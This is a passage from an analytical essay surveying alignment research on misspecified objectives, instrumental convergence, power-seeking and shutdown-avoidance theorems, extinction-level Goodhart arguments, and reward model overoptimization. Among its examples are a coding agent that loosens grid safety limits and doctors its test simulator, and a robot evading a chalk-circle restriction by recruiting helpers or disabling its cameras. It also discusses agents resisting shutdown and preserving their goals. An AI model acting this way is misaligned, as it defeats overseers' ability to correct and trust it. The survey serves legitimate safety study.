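Cross and colleagues call a machine's values *catastrophic* if every optimiser, from every starting point that gives each state some chance, eventually drives expected human value down to its lowest possible level. A partial version requires only that expected human value end up no higher than a set level η. Both versions are demanding, because values that ruin the world under only some optimisers don't count.

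The first test applies to a world with a finite number of states, each of which people and the machine score from 0 to 1. The machine passes if its score differs from the human score in at most a fraction β of states. If people give no state a perfect 1 and do not value all states equally, a machine with catastrophic values can pass whenever β allows disagreement on even one state. It can match the human scores everywhere except in the worst state, which it scores highest.

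Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a railway junction where a machine controls two switches. If both trains turn, they crash. The table shows what a Boltzmann optimiser does if all four states start out equally likely.

| State | Human value | Machine's value | Probability at k = 10 | Probability at k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 26% | 0.7% |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 4% | under 0.1% |
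| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 70% | 99.3% |

Expected human value falls from 0.5 at zero power to 0.26 at k = 10 and 0.006 at k = 50. The test would exclude this machine only if it allowed disagreement in fewer than one state in four. With 20 switches, there are 1,048,576 states, so the test would have to allow disagreement in fewer than about one in a million.

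The test can be looser if people consider some states perfect. As long as people use at least three different scores, a catastrophic set of values passes only if β allows disagreement in every perfect state and one more. If 9 of 100 states are perfect, a test that keeps disagreement below 10 percent therefore rules out catastrophic values. But this result depends partly on the strict definition of "catastrophic". If the machine ranks a perfect state and a terrible one equally high, its values don't count as catastrophic because some optimisers will choose the perfect state, even though others will choose the terrible one.

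The second test applies to a continuous world, such as one described by the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The machine passes if its score is rarely more than α away from the human score when researchers sample states at random. Cross and colleagues prove that some catastrophic values pass this test however small α is and however rare differences larger than α have to be. The proof works by adding a narrow spike to human values at the worst state, which raises that state to the top of the scale. The spike can be so narrow that random sampling almost never lands on it, but a strong enough optimiser still ends up there.

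Rare large errors caused the same trouble under selection, so a useful guarantee would have to limit the error in every state. If the machine's score never differed from the human score by more than 0.05, its favourite state could be at most 0.1 worse than the best state by human standards, because the machine might overrate its favourite by 0.05 and underrate the best by another 0.05. This is hard to guarantee because it requires checking every state, and a sample can show only that larger differences are rare.

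None of these results shows that disaster is likely. Cross and colleagues prove that such values exist and can pass the tests, but not that training would produce them. They describe the spike as unnatural and expect that, under a strict test, the most natural values to emerge would be well aligned with people. Estimating the risk would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible set of values. Machine learning seems to favour simple functions, but the probability of a given function then depends heavily on the language used to measure simplicity. The spike is much less contrived if something links the worst state to a high score, as when the robot hand fooled its judge.

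### The wrong exchange rate

In the third test, the machine's score includes every attribute that people care about and always rises with more of any of them. The score can differ from people's values only in how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another. Designers would be very lucky to have such a score. Cross and colleagues chose this test partly in response to a 2026 criticism by Neth, who found Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work insightful but thought they should have considered proxies that include every attribute in simplified form.

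The result depends on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which no attribute can increase without another decreasing. When the possible states are bounded, some machine that passes the test will push human value down to η or lower if and only if some point on the frontier is worth η or less to people. A machine that passes will end up on the frontier, because it makes any increase in one attribute that doesn't lower another. But it can end up anywhere on the frontier, including the point people like least.

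Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant run by an agent whose goal includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and which has accurate data on both. Better ingredients make customers happier but leave money for fewer meals. At one extreme, the agent buys the cheapest ingredients and serves as many meals as it can, giving up satisfaction entirely. This extreme can get the highest score even under a rule that always rewards more of either attribute, so training an agent on both may not produce the compromise the owners may have expected.

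The machine would be catastrophic in the full sense only if it reached the worst possible state. That can happen only if some state is neither better nor worse than any other on every attribute at once. Cross and colleagues show that worlds with such a state exist but don't consider them very natural.

In the two-attribute budget from earlier, a wrong exchange rate is much more dangerous when the objective lacks diminishing returns. Utility is again ln a + ln b with a + b = 10, and the best possible value is 3.22. Suppose the machine's objective is 2 ln a + ln b, which gives a twice the weight it should have. The machine chooses a = 6.67 and b = 3.33, and utility is 3.10, only slightly below the best. Even if a has ten times its proper weight, the machine stops at about a = 9.1 and utility is still 2.1. If the objective is instead 1.01a + b, the weights are almost equal, but a unit of a always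 counts for slightly more than a unit of b, however much a there already is. The machine therefore moves the whole budget to a, and utility falls without limit as b approaches zero.

In this example, diminishing returns in the objective matter much more than accurate weights. If each additional unit of something adds less to the objective, maximizing the objective will tend to keep some of everything, even with poor weights. Maximizing a fixed weighted sum can eliminate something completely because of a 1 percent error. This helps designers, since it's easier to know that people want some of each thing than to know exactly how much. But diminishing returns protect only the attributes that the objective includes.

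A small error in weighting can also do great damage when a goal takes time to reach. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that can stay at an instrumental goal, a useful step towards what people really want, or move on to the final goal. The final goal pays a large reward M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before returning. The proxy reward is correct except that it also pays M/20 for each step the agent spends at the instrumental goal. If collecting M and returning takes 1,000 steps, the final goal pays an average of M/1,000 per step, and staying at the instrumental goal pays 50 times as much. An agent that maximises its average reward therefore stays there forever, like a person who saves money for a purpose but comes to enjoy having it and never spends it.

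### How much a safe objective has to specify

If a nearly right goal is not good enough, designers might try to specify much more. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to calculate how much more they would need to specify. They consider *consequentialist* objectives, which score only outcomes and not how the machine brought them about. A designer can use such an objective to reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. An objective that rewards an AI for imitating human actions is not consequentialist, because it scores the actions themselves.

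The argument compares two kinds of ignorance. In the first, a machine acts without any information about its surroundings or about what people want. For example, an untrained neural network controlling a humanoid robot will probably make it fall over and lie there. Marklund and colleagues call the best expected value of such an uninformed policy the *contemporary value*, because the world remains roughly as people have made it. In the second, a superintelligent robot understands its surroundings perfectly but pursues an objective that has nothing to do with human wishes, such as the output of an untrained network that assigns scores to camera images. The robot would do everything it could to produce high-scoring images, and the resulting world might look nothing like ours. The best expected value of pursuing an uninformed objective is the *primordial value*.

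Marklund and colleagues assume that the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value far above it, and they count anything below a safety threshold between the two as catastrophic. In their model, the danger therefore comes from competent agents, while incompetent ones are fairly safe. In their example, a coding agent maintains software for an electricity grid and has to minimise outages and pass simulated tests. Most outages happen because protective systems shut down when a sensor passes a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. The grid now has fewer outages but a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. Designers could forbid both changes once they had thought of them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

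Their Theorem 1 sets a minimum on the information about human preferences that an objective must carry if a machine that maximises it is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) × KL(threshold ‖ baseline).

The baseline is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the value reached by pursuing an uninformed objective. The second factor is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability equal to the threshold and one with probability equal to the baseline. An outcome's *attainability* is the chance that a capable agent trying to bring it about would succeed, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome.

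Let the threshold be 0.5, the baseline 0.01 and the attainability one in a million. The divergence is

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits.

Multiplying by a million gives about 2.3 million bits.

A simplified version of the proof shows where the million comes from. In this version, outcomes fall into a million groups, and only one group will turn out to be attainable. The designer has to fix the objective before anyone knows which one. The machine will then choose the outcome in that group with the highest score. If only 1 outcome in 100 is safe, the designer needs about 2.33 bits to make the top outcome in a group safe half the time, and has to do this for all million groups because any of them could be the attainable one.

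But 2.3 million bits is less than a third of a megabyte, smaller than most phone photos. Designers who gathered this information only by asking people to choose between two responses would need at least 2.3 million choices, since each choice conveys at most one bit. That would be expensive but possible, and systems trained on human writing may already have much of the information. The theorem gives only a minimum, so a low figure doesn't show that a safe objective is easy to specify. But Marklund and colleagues need much more extreme inputs to show that specifying one is impossible in practice.

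| Baseline | Attainability | Bits per group | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 2.3 | 0.29 megabytes |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 in a million | 9.0 | 1.1 megabytes |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1 in a million | 165 | 21 megabytes |
| 0.01 | 1 in a trillion | 2.3 | 0.29 terabytes |

Lowering the baseline has little effect on the requirement, which depends on the baseline's logarithm. Attainability matters much more, since making outcomes a million times harder to attain multiplies the requirement by a million.

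Marklund and colleagues suggest that the requirement for the coding agent could reach "millions or billions of terabytes." An outcome here is the complete future record of prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to write down, and the contingency plan might need millions or billions of such outcomes. However, the number of bits needed to find a safe outcome, which is what the theorem is about, depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long they take to describe. If half of all records were safe, one bit would be enough to identify a safe one, whatever its length. With a threshold of 0.5, the requirement would reach one terabyte per group only if the baseline were roughly 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. This is conceivable, because sensible records are a tiny share of all possible sequences of that length, but Marklund and colleagues don't estimate the baseline.

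The more serious problem is that Theorem 1 treats the values of different outcomes as independent. A machine that learns that a blackout on Monday would be bad therefore learns nothing about a blackout on Tuesday. Under this assumption, it is unsurprising that the designer has to specify so much. But real objectives generalise, so a short rule against blackouts covers an enormous number of outcomes. People also fit reward models to human choices in order to predict choices that nobody has made yet.

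Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their Theorem 2 takes a first step towards removing it. They divide outcomes into known categories. All outcomes in a category have the same value, so a machine that learns about one of them knows about all of them, but it learns nothing about other categories. The same formula holds, except that attainability now means the chance that a capable agent could reach at least something in the category. (This is exact if the agent's actions have certain results; otherwise, it is the highest chance of landing in the category.)

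Marklund and colleagues argue that generalisation is unlikely to lower the requirement much. Broader categories should be easier to reach, but probably only slightly, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case they consider, an agent that is sure of the results of its actions can bring about either any outcome in a category or none of them. A category is then exactly as hard to reach as any single outcome in it, and the factor of a million remains.

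This argument is largely circular. The category of futures in which the grid stays up and nobody tampers with the safety limits contains countless different records of what happened each day. In any given environment, a capable agent could bring about some of these but not others, and it needs only one. Suppose the category contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is about 63 percent, and the minimum drops from 2.3 million bits to 3.7.

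Assuming independence within a category is as unrealistic as assuming perfect agreement, and the truth presumably lies between them. For broad categories, it's probably closer to the lower figure, since capable agents are by definition good at finding ways to achieve their goals. Drawing the categories remains difficult. Theorem 2 assumes that the machine knows which outcomes people would regard as alike, and a machine that didn't know this might put the doctored simulator in the same category as an honest test. Marklund and colleagues leave fuller treatments of generalisation to future work. They also prove that a poor objective can still be useful if the machine optimises it only weakly.

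## Why reaching the target need not end the pursuit

Giving a maximiser a finite target, even a modest one such as a million paperclips, doesn't guarantee that it will stop there. A person probably would, but a maximiser stops only if stopping has at least as high an expected utility as anything else it could do.

### The value of one more check

An agent might have a utility of 1 if a million paperclips exist and 0 if they don't. Once it has made them and is 99.99 percent sure of the count, its expected utility is 0.9999. A check that would find and repair nine in ten of any shortfalls would raise its confidence to 99.999 percent and its expected utility by 0.00009. The gain is tiny, but the agent runs the check because nothing in its goal penalizes the resources the check uses. Another check of the same quality would add 0.000009 and the one after that 0.0000009, so the gains keep shrinking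 but never reach zero.

Counting the paperclips helps the agent only if it can correct any error it finds. If the goal is to have at least a million, the agent could also guard against a shortfall by making spares.

In Bostrom's version of this example, the agent with 32 paperclips keeps testing only while no other action has a higher expected utility. People have other things to do, so they rarely recount anything a hundred times. Several finite goals would distract the agent in the same way, but only until it had met them all.

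If each check subtracts 0.0001 from the agent's utility, the agent stops, because the next check would add only 0.00009. Even a perfect check would add only 0.0001, which the penalty would cancel. Much smaller penalties also stop the agent in this example. With a penalty of 0.000001 per check, it stops after two more checks, and with a millionth of that penalty, it stops after eight.

The penalty has to apply to the right thing, though. If every check carries a penalty of 0.000001 regardless of its size, one enormous check is penalized less than two small ones, even if it requires turning a city into counting equipment. If the penalty covers only electricity, the agent has a reason to find methods that use up something else. Designers can leave things out of a penalty as easily as out of any other part of a goal.

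### Long shots and ceilings

A goal with no maximum leads to a different kind of excess, the pursuit of long shots. Suppose an agent with unbounded utility can have 900 units for certain or a one-in-a-million chance of a billion units. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.000001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000, so a maximiser takes it, although it will almost certainly end up with nothing. A higher certain reward could change this choice, but a large enough prize would make the gamble better again, however small the chance of winning. If there is always a longer shot with a higher expected utility, the agent has no best option.

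Capping utility removes this preference if the cap is low enough. With utility capped at 1,000, the gamble is worth 0.001, and the agent takes the 900. Any cap below 900 million would have the same effect, but with a cap of a trillion the agent would still gamble.

A ceiling on an agent's utility doesn't stop it from pursuing certainty. The agent with a million paperclips already has such a ceiling, since its utility can't exceed 1. Once an agent reaches its ceiling, it gains nothing from having more of anything, so it can only increase the probability that it has reached the ceiling and will stay there. If the paperclips have to last, that probability depends on rust, thieves and people with other uses for the metal. Guarding against all of them could take far more resources than making the paperclips did.

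### What almost any goal has a use for

In 2008, Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted." Bostrom developed this idea into the *instrumental convergence thesis*, the thesis that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations.

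Bostrom lists five instrumental goals. An agent that survives can keep working on its goal, and one that keeps the same goal will still be working on it later. Better reasoning helps it choose well, better technology lets it do more with what it has, and more resources give it more to work with. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people can pursue an instrumental goal without one. They file tax returns, for example, because failing to do so would interfere with their other plans.

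Whether gathering resources is worthwhile depends on how much effort and material it takes. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence with no rivals and mature technology could start colonising space by building one self-copying probe. Even a very small benefit, such as better protection for its home planet, could then justify the expansion. He adds that agents without such technology may find that extra resources take too much effort to acquire, and that competitors may already have taken the available resources.

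### The power-seeking theorem

Bostrom's argument is informal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a related result for *Markov decision processes*, a standard model in reinforcement learning. The model has a finite number of states. In each state, the agent picks an action, which takes it to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function gives every state a number, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The theorem is about maximisers because it concerns *optimal* policies, which earn the highest possible expected total of discounted rewards.

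In their main example, an agent can leave its starting point by entering a shutdown state, which it can never leave, or by going into a room on the left or a room on the right. Each room has two spots beyond its entrance. The agent can stay indefinitely in either spot on the right, but in only one of the spots on the left.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state s,

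power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the most the agent can expect to earn starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which it can no longer affect. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single random reward. A spot in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards.

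The theorem requires a symmetry in which one set of options contains a copy of the other. If we swap the labels of the two rooms, everything the agent could do on the left matches something it can do on the right, and the right room has an extra place to stay. The agent must also have no other way into either room.

"Most reward functions" has an unusual meaning here. We start with any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its numbers among the states. Whenever an arrangement makes it best to go left, swapping the rewards of the two rooms produces another that makes it best to go right. Going right is therefore best in at least as many arrangements as going left, whichever reward function we start with.

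Shutdown does badly for a similar reason if the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. The agent can settle in the shutdown state or in one of three other states. If the four rewards all differ, shutdown has the highest in only a quarter of the arrangements. Turner and Tadepalli proved in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) that avoiding shutdown is optimal in at least three-quarters of the arrangements of any reward function, whereas the original paper had guaranteed only half.

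Shutdown can be a much worse option in larger environments. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who is about to meet a ghost can either die at once or survive and reach thousands of other situations. Staying alive is optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them do not resemble the game's score.

The three-quarters figure doesn't estimate the share of real systems that would resist shutdown, because it gives every arrangement of rewards equal weight, while designers usually try to specify good ones, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. The proofs also cover only optimal policies, which systems in complicated environments rarely learn. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they say that nobody yet formally understands when seeking power in their sense takes power from others.

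### Useful to have, or worth pursuing

Bostrom infers what an agent is likely to do from what would help it. Gallow objects to this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Whether an agent seeks power also depends on what it would have to give up, the risk of failure and its other options.

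Gallow then asks what we could predict about a superintelligence if we knew nothing about its desires. He assigns a random value to each way the world might go, with the same average for all of them and no connection between one value and another. In a one-off choice between two options, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. With more options or a sequence of choices, he finds three biases:

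- The agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions whose results are more predictable. In one illustration with three options, the chances are 38, 33 and 29 percent.

- It tends to keep its desires. Suppose it can keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them and end up with a prize its new desires select. If the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is best two times in three.

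- It tends to make choices that allow more choices later. If it sees five prizes on successive days and can take only one, the first is the best only one time in five, so it will usually wait.

The last bias resembles the result of Turner and colleagues, but it doesn't always favour survival. Gallow imagines a game in which the agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Because playing can lead to more choices, an agent with random desires is more likely to play. Plans to gain power are subject to two opposing biases, because they often lead to more choices but have less predictable results. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

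Gallow's results depend heavily on how he assigns the values. The agent may care about every detail of what happens, so the value of getting rich and then making paperclips has nothing to do with the value of making the same paperclips without getting rich. This removes much of what makes money useful. The case for convergence is stronger for an agent that values only the existence of a million paperclips and doesn't care how they come about. Gallow's analysis shows that we can't predict a takeover if we know nothing about an agent's goals, but it is much less informative about an agent whose goal we know.

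In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) takes a similar view. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but thinks it may not predict much, because we can't always tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This makes sense, because an agent that controls almost everything can do almost anything its other options would have allowed.

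### What the theorem leaves out

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that predictions of catastrophe require a much stronger claim than Bostrom's, namely that many agents would seek so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Showing that power would help many agents, or even that many would seek some of it, isn't enough. Thorstad would find more money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

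An agent that values only paperclips has no such scruples, so the comparison with a bank robber doesn't apply to it. The important question is whether anyone will build such an agent. Thorstad points out that a system could be misaligned by valuing green tea slightly too much, which would be no reason to fear a takeover. He also told the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that a capable system can understand what people mean by an instruction, but weaker evidence of what it would do if it had the means to act.

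Thorstad makes three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues. One is that resistance to shutdown doesn't show that a machine would try to disempower people, only that it would be harder to stop if it did. Power in the theorem's sense is also compatible with kindness, since an agent that wants to save whales can do more for them if it has more options.

His second objection replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely within it and do harmless things such as counting sheep, but it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so by the theorem's way of counting, most reward functions favour going there. If this count predicts behaviour well, designers can make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. If it doesn't, because a sensible agent would see that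 all of Dreamland's states are much the same, counting states doesn't tell us much about shutdown either.

This objection is hard to answer without giving up the count. A defender could correctly say that an agent that wants paperclips would avoid Dreamland because there are none there. But that argument relies on what the agent wants, and it would work just as well if Dreamland had a single state. It also implies that an agent would have no reason to avoid shutdown if it were certain that its paperclips would be equally safe afterwards.

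The third objection is that the number of reward arrangements that favour avoiding shutdown doesn't tell us how likely training is to produce one of them. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives the two outcomes would make him a robber, but this doesn't mean he could easily have become one. If blackmail and murder are added to his options, most arrangements of his values would make him a criminal, but he is no more dangerous than before. The theorem still shows that a machine can resist shutdown without an instinct for survival, but estimating how often real machines would do so requires evidence about training.

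### Milk and deadlines

Some goals seem to give a machine no reason to gather resources. Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Improving its own mind or developing new technology would only delay the milk, so doing either would be irrational.

The goal of delivering milk as soon as possible is a good counterexample to the idea that every goal is a reason to seek resources first. But the goal doesn't specify when the task is over, so the agent could still start seeking resources after the delivery. It can't be completely sure that it brought milk rather than cream, or that it went to the right house. If late milk is better than none, finding and correcting a mistake still has some value, and the agent no longer has anything more urgent to do.

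A fixed deadline does more to end the pursuit. If the agent's utility is 1 when the milk arrives within ten minutes and 0 otherwise, nothing it does after the deadline can change its utility. Ten minutes is also too short for most of the projects Bostrom describes, although a deadline a century away would leave time for all of them.

Even with a ten-minute deadline, an agent that cares only about the milk would accept any harm to others for a slightly better chance of being on time. After the deadline, it has no reason to stop, because every action, including doing nothing, has the same expected utility. If it thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that its clock is fast and it still has time, that is enough reason to check again. A small penalty for each action would remove this incentive, so a deadline works better with such a penalty.

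Repeated deadlines are harder to judge. An agent that has to make a million paperclips every year would take a risk by seizing a power station to recount this year's batch, because people might switch it off before it could make the next one. That risk gives it a reason to hold back while people can resist. But because the task never ends, it also always has a reason to keep running and to weaken anyone who might stop it.

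### Whether an agent has to keep its goal

Another objection concerns goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow found most plausible. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, distinguish choosing suitable means to an end from choosing ends for good reasons. The convergence thesis relies only on the first kind of rationality. But an agent can abandon a goal without failing at that kind, because it can do whatever the goal requires while it has the goal, and it no longer needs to afterward. They conclude that rationality about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

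Even if this is right about rationality, it may not be reassuring about maximisers. Suppose an agent will make 1,000 paperclips tomorrow if it keeps its goal and none if it drops it. If it judges tomorrow by the goal it has today, keeping the goal scores 1,000 and dropping it scores 0, so a maximiser keeps it. We can predict this without assuming that dropping the goal is irrational. In the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a commenter argued that AI systems will plausibly judge the future by their present values, partly because people do roughly the same.

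An agent that judged each moment by whatever goal it had at that moment might not resist a change to its goal, since it would expect to score well on the new one. Whether an agent preserves its goal therefore depends on how designers build it or on what training happens to produce, and doesn't follow from intelligence alone.

Even agents that look ahead sometimes do best by changing their goals. Bostrom mentions one that adopts a new goal to convince others that it will keep its promises. Gallow describes another that wants to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing either button makes it want to press the other, so the only way to press the left button repeatedly is to let its goal keep changing.

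### Any goal, pursued to the extreme

*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines the most sweeping version of the argument, called *Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*. The weak form of this hypothesis is that almost any goal we could specify would lead to human extinction if a machine pursued it far enough. It is weak because it concerns only the limit of arbitrarily powerful optimisation. It leaves open whether anyone will build such an optimiser and how much optimisation would be too much. The paper takes no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

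The argument they consider has four steps:

1. Any attempt to specify human values will be imperfect, because concepts such as happiness or being alive are hard to define in terms of physics.

2. Without further constraints, an imperfect goal gives an agent reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can take apart almost anything for resources.

3. Extreme disruption would kill everyone, since people depend on their bodies and environment. People would also object long before that point, which could give the agent a reason to remove them first.

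4. Restrictions on what the agent may do will fail by default if it is powerful enough.

To illustrate the last step, they imagine people drawing a chalk circle around a robot and telling it to stay inside. The robot could persuade someone outside to carry out its instructions, or build a helper that nobody had told to stay in the circle. It could damage its cameras so it no longer saw the line, or rub out the chalk. It might also find a method nobody had foreseen.

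Deadlines and penalties for checking are the strongest challenge to the second step. The agent that lost 0.0001 per check stopped because resolving its remaining doubt would have gained it no more than that, and greater power wouldn't have changed the calculation. A supporter of the hypothesis would reply that the penalty is itself imperfectly specified, and that a powerful enough agent would find something it doesn't cover. Examples this simple can't easily settle whether it always would.

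Kovarik and colleagues list what a model would need in order to test the argument. It must be a serious attempt to represent the real situation, and it must also meet these conditions:

- The things people care about can't be basic elements of the model. If an agent has one action labelled "help" and another labelled "harm", the model assumes away the difficulty of specifying values.

- The agent must be able to change or dismantle almost any part of its environment.

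- Some outcomes must represent human extinction. CoastRunners fails here: a crash could stand for the captain's death, but not for the end of humanity.

- The agent must have at least one realistic way around restrictions. The model could include other agents that respond flexibly to it, allow it to copy itself, place the restrictions inside the environment where it can tamper with them, or contain workings that the designers don't know about.

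A rigorous proof would also require that experts can find nearly optimal strategies in the model. They can do this for simple Markov decision processes and some kinds of poker, but not for the real world. The two rooms in Turner and colleagues' example are simple enough to solve, but they contain no people and nothing to dismantle. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's budget model takes the things people care about as given, so it can't be used to test whether anyone could specify them.

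Each condition makes a model more complicated, and Kovarik and colleagues suspect that any model that meets them all may be too complicated to analyse. The alternative is to experiment with increasingly powerful systems, which would be dangerous if the hypothesis were true. They therefore suggest that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger, if it exists. They leave open whether the question could be split into parts and each part studied with a simpler model.

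## What overoptimisation looks like in trained models

Nobody can safely test what an arbitrarily powerful optimiser would do, but researchers can train ordinary systems on a proxy while also measuring a "true score" that is closer to the intended goal. As the proxy score rises, the true score may rise more slowly, level off or fall. If it rises more slowly, the system is still improving, but by less than the proxy score indicates. Once the true score levels off, further optimisation is wasted effort, but only a fall in the true score counts as overoptimisation in the strict sense.

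### A reward model in place of people

Tracing such a curve with human judges would take an enormous number of judgements, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The researchers used it to score pairs of responses and marked the higher-scoring response in each pair as the better one. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model's responses against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

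A language model's responses can be optimised against a proxy by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. This leaves the model unchanged but shifts the distribution of the final responses, and the KL divergence between the new distribution and the original is log n − (n − 1)/n nats. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself.

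For best-of-n, the gold score closely followed the formula

true score = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. A score of 0 is the average for unselected responses, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. While d is small, the true score rises almost in proportion to it. The loss grows with d², however, so it eventually overtakes the gain. The peak comes at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance nothing is left of the improvement.

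Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Responses to choose from | KL divergence (nats) | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The decline is slow because d depends on the logarithm of n. Choosing from 60,000 responses takes 400 times as much work as choosing from 150 and still keeps two-thirds of the peak gain.

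Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had tried at most 1,000 responses per prompt, and it later predicted the results for up to 60,000. Past the point where the gain disappears, the formula implies losses without limit. That part of the curve is extrapolation because, with the constants above, it begins at 24 million responses, far more than they tried.

For reinforcement learning, a different formula fitted better:

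true score = d(α − β log d).

This curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance. All the improvement is gone when the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-n.

Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain or harm. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score rather than KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare optimisation pressure between methods. A language model can change a great deal in ways unrelated to the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can have a large effect on its behaviour.

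### What moves the peak

Gao and colleagues think the gold score fell mainly because of extremal failure, in which the proxy misjudges responses unlike those it learned from. Independent, normally distributed errors alone would not have made the score fall. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which fits this explanation, and the improvement was smooth enough to predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size.

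More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data raised the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same data left it unchanged.

In a comparison of just two language models, size had little effect on overoptimisation. The model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and had less to gain, but both reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the trade-off and had much the same effect as stopping early.

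Developers can also collect fresh judgements and retrain the proxy as the language model changes. Gao and colleagues didn't test this experimentally, but they calculated that k rounds of it would raise the final true score by βd log k if α and β stayed the same in every round.

The main weakness of this work is that it uses a gold model in place of a person. The experiments measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far people's judgements depart from what they want, as happened with the robot hand. The gold model and the proxies also shared an architecture, so they may have made some of the same mistakes, and exploiting those would not lower the gold model's score.

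A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), used a different judge and still found a peak in the true score, which was how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to human-written ones. The paper studied *direct alignment* methods, which train a language model on people's preferences without building a separate reward model, so there is no explicit proxy score to exploit. It reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with a typical error half that of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers didn't remove the overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

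### More capable agents and faulty rewards

In these experiments, a larger language model exploited its proxy no more than a smaller one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found a different pattern in four simulated control tasks: directing self-driving cars, setting Covid restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes and playing the video game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty rewards across these tasks, trained agents on each, and scored the agents on the reward they had designated as the true one. Within a task, the largest network had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

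| Task | Fault in the reward | Did the true score fall as networks grew? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | – |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
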